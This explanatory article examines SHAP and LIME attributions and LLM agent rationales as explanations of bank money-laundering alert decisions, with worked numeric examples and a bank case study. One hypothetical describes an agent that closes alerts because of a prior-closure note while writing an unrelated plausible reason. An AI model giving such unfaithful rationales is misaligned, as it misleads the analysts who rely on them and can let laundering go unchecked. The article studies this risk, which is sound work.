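# Feature attributions and language-model rationales as explanations of money-laundering alert decisions

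## How an alert is scored, decided and explained

Money laundering is disguising criminal proceeds as lawful income. The law requires banks to look for it in their customers' transactions and report what they find suspicious. Large banks cannot do this manually, so they use software to monitor accounts and flag some customers or sets of transactions for review. Each flag is called an alert. Someone then decides whether to close the alert, keep monitoring the customer, or escalate the alert to a deeper investigation. This decision is called the alert's disposition. In the United States, the most serious alerts end in a suspicious activity report (SAR), which the bank files with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN).

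Banks now use machine learning to help flag activity and decide the resulting alerts. A score model computes a risk score from facts about a customer's behaviour, called features. An agent, which is a language model that can look up records with software tools, investigates the alert and either recommends a disposition or makes it. Banks explain the score with feature attributions, which give each feature a number for how much it contributed. SHAP and LIME are the best-known attribution methods. The agent explains the disposition by writing out its reasons, called the agent rationale. Both explanations can end up in the same alert's record, and a reader could easily take either one for an account of why the bank acted as it did. However, it is unclear whether either shows what drove the decision.

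### A restaurant's score

An invented example makes the steps easier to follow. A bank's score model uses three features, and a restaurant's account has all of them:

- P: money passes straight through, so that most of what comes in leaves again within 48 hours.
- N: the account is new.
- C: the customer makes cash deposits just under the reporting threshold. (In the United States, banks must report cash transactions that total more than $10,000 in a business day.)

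The bank compares the restaurant with a reference customer who has none of the three. These are the scores, all invented, that the model gives to each combination:

| Features present | Score |
|---|---|
| None (the reference customer) | 10 |
| P | 30 |
| N | 15 |
| C | 20 |
| P and N | 60 |
| P and C | 45 |
| N and C | 25 |
| P, N and C (the restaurant) | 80 |

The bank's system raises an alert at 50. The restaurant scores 80, so it gets one.

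The features' separate effects do not add up to the restaurant's score. On its own, P raises the score 20 points above the reference customer's, N raises it 5 and C raises it 10. Together, these effects would give the restaurant a score of 45, which is too low to raise an alert. Its actual score is 35 points higher, mostly because of how P and N combine. Fast-moving money in a new account scores 60, which is 25 more than the two separate effects would give. SHAP is a rule for dividing such joint effects among the features.

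The table also shows which features the alert depended on. Without the cash deposits (C), the restaurant would score 60 instead of 80, which would still set off an alert. Without the new account (N) it would score 45, and without the pass-through money (P) only 25, both too low for an alert. So N and P were both necessary, and together they were enough.

Nobody can write out such a table for a real score model. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move money. The system's model has 280 features, so even if each were a plain yes or no, the table would need 2<sup>280</sup> rows, a number with 85 digits. The system instead computes SHAP values for each customer above the alert threshold and picks out the ten largest. A language model turns these into a short text that analysts read when they first sort the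 alerts.

### From alert to report

An alert leads to an investigation, which may or may not end in a suspicious activity report (SAR). FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the suspicious-activity chapter of the manual shared by US bank examiners, describes the stages (FFIEC is the council through which the federal bank regulators coordinate; BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act). First, software or an employee identifies unusual activity. Staff then investigate the alert, and a person or committee decides whether to file a SAR. If they decide to file, the bank completes and submits the report. It may have to report again if the activity continues.

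A bank generally has 30 days to file a suspicious activity report after it first detects facts that may call for one, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. The period begins only once someone has reviewed the transaction and judged it suspicious under the regulation, not when the transaction is flagged. A transaction that is unusual for a customer may be legitimate, and FFIEC gives the examples of a house sale, an inheritance and a gift.

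For that review, staff use what the bank knows about the customer, including the due-diligence file, and may also search outside sources. For transactions of $5,000 or more, the bank must report if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money is tied to crime or that the customer is trying to evade the Bank Secrecy Act. It must also report a transaction that has no apparent lawful purpose, or is out of character for the customer, if it knows of no reasonable explanation for it after examining the facts. The bank does not have to prove a crime. FFIEC calls the decision to file "an inherently subjective judgment".

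Feature C shows the difference between a flag and a suspicion. Breaking up cash deposits is a crime, called structuring, only when the purpose is to avoid the $10,000 report. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued jointly with the federal bank regulators, states in its first answer that transactions at or near $10,000 do not by themselves require a SAR. The bank needs some reason to suspect that the customer meant to evade the report. A score model can use the amounts and dates of the deposits, but its inputs don't include the restaurant owner's reason for choosing those amounts, so somebody has to work that out from the file.

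In the same document, FinCEN and the regulators now say that banks need not document a decision not to file, and that a short statement will usually be enough if they choose to. This relaxes the examiners' manual, which asks banks to record their specific reason for filing or not filing. FFIEC directs examiners to the newer guidance. So if an agent handled a closed alert, its rationale may well be the fullest record of the reasons for closing it.

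### When an agent reads the file

First National Bank of Omaha already uses agents of this kind and credits them with halving the time it takes to research alerts (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). In October 2026 the banking-technology company FIS opened its investigations agent, which Anthropic built, to all US banks, according to FinTech Global's *FIS opens AML agent to non-clients as alert volumes soar* (2026).

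Agents vary in how much they may decide on their own. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) sketches a money-laundering agent that works an alert from start to finish and recommends a disposition with its reasoning. An analyst must approve before anything happens, and the agent has no authority to close a case or file a report. The paper also sketches a more autonomous agent for trade surveillance, the search for market abuse. This agent closes low-scoring alerts by itself, with a documented rationale, and escalates any that involve a restricted security or an unknown pattern. The analyst can check the first agent's rationale before the decision, but the second agent's rationale for closing an alert is read only after the alert is closed, if at all.

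In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) describe a design for such a system, which they tested on synthetic data. Each alert comes with the rule or score that triggered it, the transactions, the customer file, the bank's policies and descriptions of known laundering patterns, and any earlier cases the bank has. The language model uses this material to produce a disposition (dismiss, monitor or escalate), a rationale that must cite items of evidence, a measure of confidence, and suggested next steps.

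The score is only one item in that bundle, and the model can disregard it. The disposition and the rationale are separate outputs, and the format does not guarantee that the reasons in the rationale produced the disposition. Torres and colleagues count explanations that are not faithful to the decision among the risks of using language models here. Their design checks for this by changing a fact and seeing whether the decision and the cited evidence change with it.

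In the invented example, an agent reads the restaurant's customer file and closes the alert. It writes that the cash fits the restaurant trade.

### Two questions about one alert

Why the score was high and why the agent closed the alert are questions about different systems. A case file that holds both SHAP values and a written rationale makes it easy to treat them as one question.

The restaurant's SHAP values only divide the 70-point difference between the reference customer's score of 10 and the restaurant's score of 80 among the three features. The score model runs before the agent opens the file, so the SHAP values would be the same if the agent had escalated the alert instead of closing it. They therefore cannot explain why the agent closed it. All three features raise the score, yet the agent decided that the risk was acceptable, probably because of something in the customer file,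 which is not an input to the score model.

In some arrangements, the score and a cut-off determine the disposition, so an attribution of the score bears directly on it. For example, the Dutch Banking Association's *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring* describes models that automatically close alerts scoring below a threshold. In a mixed case, the agent may also read the score, or the SHAP values themselves, and give them some weight. SHAP run on the score model does not measure that weight, because it depends on the agent.

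So only the rationale is meant to answer the second question, but "the cash fits the restaurant trade" addresses only C, the one feature that wasn't needed to raise the alert. It leaves out the money being gone within two days and the newness of the account, which together would have raised the alert even for a restaurant with no odd cash deposits.

The agent's sentence is weak even as a remark about cash, because it would be just as true of a restaurant that launders money as of an honest one. FFIEC's *Risks Associated with Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing* gives a restaurant as its example of a business that criminals use to launder cash. They choose restaurants because a restaurant's cash deposits do not look unusual. The volume of deposits may reveal the laundering, since it will probably be higher than at similar restaurants in the area, and a careful investigator would want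 that comparison.

None of this shows that the agent misreported its reasons. It may have closed the alert because of the cash and ignored the rest, in which case the rationale accurately records poor work. Saying more requires distinguishing how good a reason is from whether the agent acted on it.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

The standard terms come from research on language processing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness (some authors say fidelity), which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Their example of a plausible but unfaithful explanation comes from a program that learns from human-written explanations to produce a text for each of another model's decisions. The texts will sound right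 because the program learned to imitate human explanations, but nothing ties them to what the other model did. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that the worst case may be giving such an explanation to someone who has to act on it, such as a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the explanation shows how the model reached it.

An explanation's faithfulness can only be judged against a particular output. SHAP values might be highly faithful to the restaurant's score of 80 and still explain nothing about the decision to close the alert. The agent's rationale has to be judged against that decision.

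A correct decision can come with an unfaithful explanation. Suppose that the restaurant is honest, that its file also contains a note saying an analyst closed a similar alert in the spring, and that the agent closes nearly every alert with such a note, whatever else is in the file. The agent correctly closes this alert and writes that the cash fits the trade. That is true, but the agent closed the alert because of the note. Any competent writer, including a language model, could have written the same sentence knowing only that the customer was a restaurant and that the alert was to be closed. The harm comes when another restaurant has the same kind of note and does launder money. The agent closes that alert too, with an equally sensible sentence, and nobody relying on the rationales would know to look at the notes.

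This is why checking whether decisions are right does not show whether explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a model's mistakes need faithful explanations as much as its successes do, so comparing explanations with the correct answer does not test faithfulness. They also reject human judgement as a test, because people who could tell by reading whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. An analyst who finds the agent's rationale convincing has judged only its plausibility.

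An explanation can also be useful without showing what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the tool than without it, because the nicer-looking highlights accompany the correct answers, but every highlight would misrepresent what the model relied on.

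The problem is worse with language models that explain themselves. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) conjectured that this may be partly due to their training: developers tune the models on people's ratings of their answers, which could reward explanations that people like over ones that are accurate. It is better established that the accuracy of these explanations is hard to measure. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers still cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on indirect tests, each with its own assumptions, whose results can differ from one task or model to another.

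An incomplete explanation can still be worth having. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect that strict faithfulness will probably never be found, and they propose asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose. For an alert, a reasonable minimum is that the rationale names the evidence the disposition depended on. We can test this roughly by removing the spring note from the restaurant's file and running the agent again several times, since its output can vary. If it now escalates, the note mattered, and a rationale that mentions only cash left out evidence the decision depended on.

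## How SHAP and LIME explain a risk score

The score model gave the restaurant 80 points and the reference customer 10. SHAP and LIME both explain this gap by having the model score many altered versions of the restaurant's data and summarising the results as one number per feature. They alter the data and summarise the scores differently, so they can give different numbers for the same alert.

### Dividing 70 points among three features

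SHAP's rule comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how players who win a prize together should divide it when what each one adds depends on who else is playing. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee built SHAP on this rule in 2017, with features as the players and the score as the prize. Feature *i* receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

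*F* is the set of all features, and *d* is the number of features, which is three for the restaurant. *S* is any group of features without *i*, including the empty group, and |*S*| is its size. *v*(*S*) is the score of a customer with the restaurant's values for the features in *S* and the reference customer's values for the rest, so the eight invented scores are all the values of *v*. The square bracket is how much the score rises when *i* is added to the group.

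The fraction in front is a weight (3! means 3 × 2 × 1). Imagine turning the reference customer into the restaurant one feature at a time, in a random order. The weight is the chance that exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. The formula therefore gives each feature the average of what it adds over all possible orders, and with three features there are only six:

| Order | P adds | N adds | C adds |
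|---|---|---|---|
| P, N, C | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| P, C, N | 20 | 35 | 15 |
| N, P, C | 45 | 5 | 20 |
| N, C, P | 55 | 5 | 10 |
| C, P, N | 25 | 35 | 10 |
| C, N, P | 55 | 5 | 10 |
| **Average (SHAP value)** | **36.7** | **19.2** | **14.2** |

Every row adds up to 70, so the SHAP values do too, apart from rounding. The account's newness (N) adds only 5 points if it comes before the pass-through money (P), but 30 or 35 if it comes after.

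Splitting each joint effect equally among the features that produce it gives the same values. P, N and C add 20, 5 and 10 points on their own. Combining P and N adds another 25, combining P and C adds another 5, and combining N and C adds nothing extra. Having all three together adds 5 more. So the cash deposits (C) get their own 10 points, half of the 5 they share with P, and a third of the 5 that all three share, for a total of 14.2. Most of N's 19.2 points come from its half of the 25 it shares with P.

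Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four conditions. The shares add up to the whole (completeness). Interchangeable features get equal shares. A feature that never changes the score gets a share of zero. If a model is the sum of two others, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in those two (linearity). These are sensible conditions for fair division, but none of them involves an alert threshold.

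### Fourteen points that made no difference to the alert

SHAP attributes a fifth of the 70 points to the cash deposits (C), but the restaurant would still score 60 without them, which is enough to raise the alert. Removing either N or P would prevent it. A feature can therefore have a sizeable SHAP value without affecting whether the bank raised the alert.

With an old account, the restaurant would score 45. An analyst who instead subtracted N's 19.2 points from 80 would get 60.8 and wrongly conclude that the restaurant would still have set off an alert. Subtraction fails because N's SHAP value is an average over the orders in which features can be added, and in half of them P is added after N. The restaurant does have P, and when P and C are already present, adding N raises the score by 35 points.

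Applying Shapley's formula to the alert instead of the score gives a better answer, because it explains the event the analyst is asking about. An alert counts as 1 and no alert as 0. Only two of the eight combinations, P with N and all three together, reach the threshold of 50, so P and N get one half each and C gets zero. Systems such as the money-mule detector with 280 features instead apply SHAP to the score, and an analyst who sees only the resulting list cannot tell which features the alert depended on.

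Kumar and colleagues make a broader version of this complaint in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. They argue that Shapley values solve a different problem from the ones people propose using them for, and they advise against using them except in narrow settings where the numbers have a clear interpretation.

### Computing SHAP values for a real model

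A model with 280 features has too many combinations of features to score them all, so KernelSHAP, the general-purpose method for computing SHAP values, scores a sample and fits a linear equation to the results. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The equation starts from the reference score and adds one number for each feature that is present. The fit gives the most weight to combinations with very few or nearly all of the features, and it must reproduce the customer's score exactly.

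This procedure gives exactly the SHAP values in the table if it uses all eight of the restaurant's scores, and estimates of them if it uses only a sample. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that the sampling error can break guarantees that hold for the exact values, such as the guarantee that a feature never loses credit when a change to the model makes that feature count for more.

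Many score models are large collections of decision trees, and for these the TreeSHAP algorithm calculates SHAP values quickly. Its results are exact for whichever definition of an absent feature the user has chosen. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on the customer's features that ends in a number, and the model adds up the numbers from all its trees. By linearity, the model's SHAP values are the sums of the values for each tree, and one tree tests only a few features. If a tree adds 25 points for customers with both P and N and nothing for anyone else, P and N get 12.5 points each, and the other 278 features get zero without anyone having to try them out. TreeSHAP does this calculation for every branch of every tree.

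*Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that TreeSHAP values change in steps. A rise from 85% to 86% in the share of money leaving the restaurant's account within 48 hours would make the values jump if one of the trees has a threshold between those two figures. Otherwise, the values would stay the same.

SHAP values can also be hard to interpret because of their units. SAS's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Anti-Money Laundering*, a software vendor's guide, explains that logistic regression adds up its inputs in log-odds and then converts the total into a probability. (For a probability *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are their logarithm.) Boosted trees, a common kind of tree model, usually do the same when they classify customers, so TreeSHAP normally gives their SHAP values in log-odds. A contribution of +1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which raises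 a probability of 1% to 2.7%, or one of 50% to 73%. An analyst who sees "+1" beside a feature therefore can't tell how much it raised the probability without knowing the starting probability.

The choice of scale also affects how SHAP divides the score. If the restaurant's scores were probabilities in per cent, the SHAP values in log-odds would be 1.83 for P, 0.94 for N and 0.81 for C. C's value is 86% of N's on this scale, but 74% of N's on the points scale. Both sets of values are correct for the same model and customer.

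### What it means for a feature to be absent

In the invented example, a missing feature took the reference customer's value. A real model also can't score a customer whose 48-hour share is blank, so the explanation method has to fill in a value. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compare eight ways of doing this, all of which produce Shapley values. The most important difference is between a fixed baseline, a marginal definition and a conditional one.

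A small example shows how they differ. Suppose a model has two features: whether most of a customer's money leaves within 48 hours, and whether most of it leaves within 72 hours. The model ignores the second feature and gives a score of 30 if the first is true and 10 if it isn't. Half of the reference population has both features and half has neither, so the average score is 20. An alerted customer has both and scores 30.

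| How an absent feature gets its value | Points to divide | 48-hour feature | 72-hour feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline: from one chosen customer, here one with neither feature | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Marginal: from a reference customer picked at random | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Conditional: from a random reference customer who matches the alerted one on the features present | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The conditional definition gives half of the credit to a feature that the model does not use, because the features are correlated. In this population, every customer whose money left within 72 hours also had it leave within 48, so knowing that it left within 72 raises the expected score to 30. Researchers describe the choice of definition as one between being true to the model and being true to the data. If the question is what drove the score, the conditional answer is wrong here. It would lead an analyst,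 or an auditor checking whether the model uses a forbidden feature, to investigate a feature that had no effect.

The marginal definition also has a problem with correlated features. It mixes the alerted customer's values with another customer's, so the model has to score impossible customers, such as one whose money left within 48 hours but was still there after 72. That did no harm in this example because the model ignored the second feature. A model that used both features would not have been trained on any such customer, so its score for one could be almost anything, but that score would still go into the SHAP values.

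No definition of SHAP values did best on every measure that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tried. A baseline of zeros did best on a test that removed the top features, but it ranked features differently from the definitions that draw on real customers. The reader of a case file therefore needs to know which definition was used, and also which reference population, because that choice changes the numbers too.

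Correlated features cause a further problem when a bank retrains its model. If two features carry nearly the same information, a model may learn to rely on either one, partly by chance, so two equally accurate models can rank them in opposite orders. An explanation method that gives the same ranking for both models must then be wrong about one of them, unless it ranks the features as tied. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves this and reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

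Their result concerns a feature's average importance across many customers, so it matters most when a bank describes which features its model generally relies on. It matters less for a single alert, because one particular model scored the restaurant and SHAP can be faithful to that model. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over 25 or more retrained models and reporting ties. Averaging produces a steadier ranking, but it would make the explanation of a single alert worse, because only one of those models produced the score.

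### How LIME works

LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, replaces the score model with a simpler one that imitates it in the neighbourhood of one customer. Pousette and Rosendal (2024), in *Explainable Anti-Money Laundering*, a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology, work through an example of the sampling in the common version for tables of data. The whole procedure goes like this:

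1. Divide the range of each feature into four bands, and note which band the customer falls into. The restaurant's 48-hour share might be in the top band.
2. Make up thousands of customers by picking a band at random for each feature and then a value within it.
3. Have the score model score each of them.
4. Describe each made-up customer by a row of ones and zeros, with a one wherever the customer is in the same band as the real one.
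5. Give more weight to the made-up customers who are closer to the real one.
6. Fit a linear equation that predicts the scores from the ones and zeros. Its coefficients are the explanation.

A LIME coefficient estimates how much the risk score, for cases similar to this customer, depends on a feature being in the customer's band. If the restaurant's share is 85% and the top band starts at 70%, LIME treats 71% and 99% the same as 85%.

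The restaurant's features are yes-or-no facts, so no banding is needed, and the eight invented scores can serve as the sample. A linear fit that weights all eight equally gives P 36.25 points, N 18.75 and C 13.75, plus a starting value of 1.25. These are close to the SHAP values. But the equation predicts 70 for the restaurant, the customer it is meant to explain, which scored 80, and this 10-point error is the largest in the fit.

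The equation fits the scores well by the usual measure, accounting for 90% of their variation, but it wrongly predicts an alert for a customer with P and C and an old account. It gives that customer a score of 51.25, just above the threshold, while the model's score is 45. An analyst who relied on the equation would wrongly think that P and C were enough to trigger the alert without the new account.

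LIME's closeness weights would change these figures. If the weight halves for each feature that differs from the restaurant's, for example, the coefficients become 42.2 for P, 23.9 for N and 15.6 for C, and the prediction for the restaurant rises to 75.4. The user has to choose how quickly the weight falls off, and there is no natural setting. KernelSHAP fits the same sort of equation, and with three features it differs from the equally weighted fit only in forcing the equation to give exactly 10 for the reference customer and 80 for the restaurant.

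LIME's results also vary from run to run, because it makes up its customers at random. As an extreme case, suppose one run produced only four of the eight combinations: none, P, P with N, and all three. The best fit would give P 20 points, N 30 and C 20, and the new account would look like the main reason for the score. A run that produced none, C, N with C, and all three would give P 55, N 5 and C 10. Each equation fits its own sample perfectly. Using thousands of made-up customers makes such swings much smaller, but when there are hundreds of features, even that many customers cover very few of the possible combinations. Fixing the random seed makes the result repeatable but no more accurate.

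### Testing attributions against a known answer

It is hard to check whether an attribution is faithful, because for most models nobody knows which features the model relied on. One way to avoid this problem is to test attributions on a model simple enough to read. Psychoula, Gutmann and colleagues (2021) did this in *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection*, using a logistic regression trained on 24 features from a public set of card transactions. They took the ten features with the largest weights as the correct answer. For one transaction, LIME's top ten included seven of these features and SHAP's included eight. Two random lists of ten out of 24 would share about four on average.

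This is encouraging, but the comparison is flawed because the weights show which features matter to the logistic regression in general, while LIME and SHAP explain one transaction. If a transaction has an average value for a heavily weighted feature, that feature contributes nothing to its score, and a faithful explanation should leave it out. So eight out of ten might be a better result than ten out of ten. When Psychoula and colleagues ran SHAP on two anomaly detectors, only four features matched, about the number expected by chance. That doesn't count against SHAP, since a different model needn't rely on the same features.

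Pousette and Rosendal simulated payments among 100,000 accounts, including money laundering, and trained a graph neural network, a model that scores an account partly by the accounts it trades with. They then generated the same data without the laundering. They reasoned that if an account's features changed a lot between the two versions, those features should be the important ones.

Pousette and Rosendal counted how many of the correct top ten features each method found for 500 flagged accounts in each of three datasets. Under one version of this standard, LIME found 36% to 42% of them and SHAP found 43% to 48%, compared with 32% expected by chance. LIME's top ten also included unchanged features more than 400 times out of 5,000, while SHAP's did so once or twice. Pousette and Rosendal suspect that LIME's linear equation fitted the model badly. They call the overall result inconclusive because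 low agreement could mean that either the explanations or the standard was wrong.

The standard used to judge the explanations looks like the bigger problem. It records how laundering changed an account in the simulation, but the network might have flagged the launderer by some other sign. Comparing explanations with this record tests whether the model and the explanation are both right, so Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to judging faithfulness by correct answers applies here too.

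The thesis also runs a test that involves only the model. It replaces features with their average values one after another, in order of importance, and records how much the output changes. For both LIME and SHAP, replacing about 15 of the 31 features had little effect, and these were the features with the smallest attributions, as expected if the attributions are faithful. This evidence is weaker than it seems because many of the features overlap. For example, removing the median payment changes little if the average payment is still there. A removal test also requires a substitute value for the removed feature, which raises the same problem of defining absence.

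### When the methods disagree

In the same thesis, LIME, SHAP and a third method designed for graph networks shared 40% to 60% of their five to ten most important features. Random rankings would share on average 16% of the top five and 32% of the top ten. The methods gave a feature the same rank only 10% to 20% of the time. Some of the disagreement may come from how Pousette and Rosendal adapted LIME and SHAP to a network, which involved overwriting neighbouring accounts' features as well as the account's own.

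Different explanation algorithms tend to give widely different results, according to *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025), which cites Krishna and colleagues (2022) among its evidence. *Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it* (2023) reports a researcher's similar point about SHAP and LIME, and adds that small differences in the model can greatly change the explanation a single method gives.

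SHAP and LIME can disagree about a feature without either being wrong. SHAP takes the difference between the customer's score and the average score of a reference population, which may be very unlike the customer, and divides it among the features. LIME estimates which features affect the score among similar customers. Suppose a model's score climbs steeply as the 48-hour share goes from 0 to 60% and is flat after that. For a restaurant at 85%, SHAP with a reference of 0% gives the share a large attribution, while LIME with a narrow neighbourhood gives it almost none. An analyst who sees only one of these results, labelled "top reasons", cannot tell which comparison it makes.

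### Impossibility theorems

Whatever its settings, SHAP can fail to show how the model behaves near the customer, for instance whether the score would fall if one feature went down a little. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves that for any moderately rich class of models, using SHAP to answer such questions can be no better than guessing at random. The result holds for every attribution method that is both complete and linear.

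Two models that use only the 48-hour share show why. Both give a score of 10 when the share is 0% and 40 when it is 60%, so completeness forces the attribution for a customer at 60% to be 30, whatever the scores in between. In the first model, the score rises steadily, so lowering the share to 55% reduces the score to 37.5. In the second, the score peaks at 45 when the share is 50% and then declines, so the same change raises the score to 42.5. Someone who knows only the attribution cannot tell whether lowering the share will raise or lower the score.

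The theorem describes the worst case, so it does not show that SHAP misleads on any particular bank's model. But Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained neural networks and found that the problem arises in practice. The theorem does not apply to linear models, because they behave the same way everywhere. Caraker and colleagues misstate it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP has both.

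In a later paper, *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) argue that the conditions are at fault. They show that for any model with one feature, as in the example above, completeness and the rule that an unused feature gets zero attribution are enough to determine the attribution. They propose keeping linearity, no longer requiring the other two conditions, and building attributions from those of very simple models.

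Günther and colleagues think that explaining a complex model one data point at a time is a flawed approach. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could have produced it. By this definition, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees in general but informative for shallow trees, which have only a few levels of tests. It isn't clear how much the result for shallow trees helps a bank. The trees in a boosted model are usually shallow, but the model adds up hundreds of them, and the sum is equivalent to one very deep tree. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could supplement a single explanation, for example with a guarantee that it holds for all similar customers.

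*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that its theorem is bleaker than Bilodeau's because it covers very simple functions with just one group of correlated features. The paper proposes giving credit to groups of features instead. That would suit the restaurant, where "fast-moving money in a new account" describes what the model picked up better than separate numbers for P and N.

Molnar, who has written a book on SHAP, defends explanation methods on practical grounds in *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* He points out that SHAP recovers the coefficients of a linear model and accurately traces the effects in an additive model, where each feature has its own separate effect. In his experience, different methods usually give a coherent picture, and he considers an imperfect explanation worth using if it does more good than harm. He also says that interpretation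 gets trickier when features interact, which matters for the restaurant because half of its 70 points come from interactions.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on cases that will show it. For the restaurant's alert, this takes three runs, each with one feature removed, which give scores of 60, 45 and 25. A model with 280 features needs 280 runs to remove each feature singly and 39,060 to remove every pair. That is a lot of computing for one alert, but far less than the 2<sup>280</sup> runs needed to try every combination of features.

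SAS describes a chart that shows how a model's probability changes with one feature when all the others are held constant. In its example, marking a customer as a politically exposed person (someone in prominent public office, or close to such a person) raises the average probability from about 0.3 to 0.8. For one transaction, the same change raises it only from about 0.6 to 0.8. An investigator working on that transaction needs the figures for it, not the averages.

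Direct tests that change one feature at a time can miss warning signs that SHAP would credit. If a customer has two warning signs and either would be enough for an alert, removing either one leaves the alert in place, so both appear irrelevant. Shapley's formula would give each of them half of the credit. Direct tests also need a realistic replacement value, and may have to change several features at once if they are strongly correlated. Still, a direct test produces an actual score for a stated case, which an analyst can compare with the threshold.

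### SHAP at Bunq

Deeploy's *Ensuring transparency & good governance in anti-money-laundering and other high-risk applications*, which the British government published in December 2023, describes how Bunq, a Dutch online bank, explains its transaction-monitoring model to analysts. SHAP identifies the ten features that most influence a transaction's risk, and the analyst sees them with their weights. An analyst checks every flagged transaction and either reports it to the financial intelligence unit or clears it and records why the flag was a false alarm. The developers use this feedback to improve the model.

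According to Deeploy, which supplied the software, explanations cut the time per case by almost 90%. The figure comes from the companies themselves and measures speed, not whether analysts decide better. The explanations also take so much computing that analysts don't get them right away. Psychoula and colleagues timed explanations for one transaction and a gradient-boosted model. General-purpose SHAP took two minutes with a reference population of 600 and four minutes with 4,000, while LIME took five seconds. The researchers still preferred SHAP with the smaller population, because LIME's explanations matched the model's predictions poorly on data with many categories.

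A list of ten features also loses completeness, the property that makes SHAP values add up, unless it includes a line for the total of the remaining features. If Bunq's system had flagged the restaurant, the analyst would see P, N and C with weights of 36.7, 19.2 and 14.2, and could reasonably start with the money that leaves within two days. Somebody would have to run the model again to find out that the flag would have stood without the cash deposits.

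## Language models that put SHAP values into words

Analysts at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, used to see SHAP values as a chart beside each customer's score. They found the charts slow to read, and hard to use without knowing how the bank defined each feature. So OCBC added a language model that turns the values into a short text, called a SHAP narrative. The model only describes the values, but it can omit some, misstate them or add information that isn't in them.

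### From 280 features to a list of red flags

OCBC staff describe this money-mule system in *Detection, Attribution, Narration*. Most of the system's 280 features concern a customer's transactions over the past 7, 30, 90 or 180 days. For example, a burst of activity produces a high ratio of transactions in the past 7 days to those in the past 180.

A LightGBM model, which is a set of boosted decision trees, uses the features to estimate the probability that the customer is a money mule. Its training data came from customers under police seizure orders and cases the bank's investigators had decided. The model scores 20,000 to 30,000 customers a week, but the analysts can investigate only about 100, so the bank raises an alert when the score is 0.8 or more.

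The system then keeps the ten largest TreeSHAP contributions to each alerted customer's score, in log-odds, whether they raise or lower it. For each one, the language model receives the feature's name, meaning, value and SHAP value. It also receives the feature's 50th and 90th percentiles across all cases, which show whether a value such as 97 counterparties is high.

The prompt requires the language model to list red flags in plain language, give a reason for each and name the features that support it. The model must cite only the ten features and not speculate beyond the data. An analyst reads the text, investigates the customer and decides whether the alert was right. These decisions later help retrain the score model.

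### Ratings on twenty alerts

OCBC tested three language models on 20 alerts that analysts had already confirmed as mules. Independent evaluators rated the texts from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them:

| Measure | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Next-80B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 4.20 | 3.65 | 2.55 |
| Plausible typology | 3.50 | 3.35 | 2.75 |
| Completeness | 2.90 | 3.30 | 2.80 |
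| Actionability | 3.35 | 3.35 | 2.60 |
| Seconds per alert | 5.7 | 20.2 | 40.4 |

The bank chose GPT-OSS-120B, which was the most accurate and the fastest. Its average score of 4.20 doesn't show how often it made mistakes. Sixteen perfect texts and four with the lowest mark would give that average, and so would four perfect texts and sixteen with a minor mistake.

Of these measures, only factual accuracy mainly compares the text with the model's input. The evaluators gave marks for matching the data to a typology, which is a known pattern of laundering, such as money passing straight through an account. Completeness meant covering what an analyst would expect to see, especially values above the 90th percentile. But an unusually high value can lower a score, so a text could look complete to an analyst and still misrepresent what drove the score.

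The most common errors were misreading the ratio of money in to money out and overstating SHAP values, occasionally by a factor of ten. On a log-odds scale, a contribution of 0.34 multiplies the odds that the customer is a mule by 1.4, while one of 3.4 would multiply them by 30.

All 20 customers were mules, so the ratings don't show what the models write about an innocent customer with a high score, the case where a persuasive list of red flags could do the most harm.

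### The first month of use

Under OCBC's old system of fixed rules, analysts confirmed 61% of 211 monthly alerts as mules. In the new system's first month, they confirmed 89% of 302. Confirmed mules therefore rose from about 129 to 269, while false alarms fell from about 82 to 33. Although this covers only one month at one bank, it is good evidence that the score model picks out customers better than the rules did.

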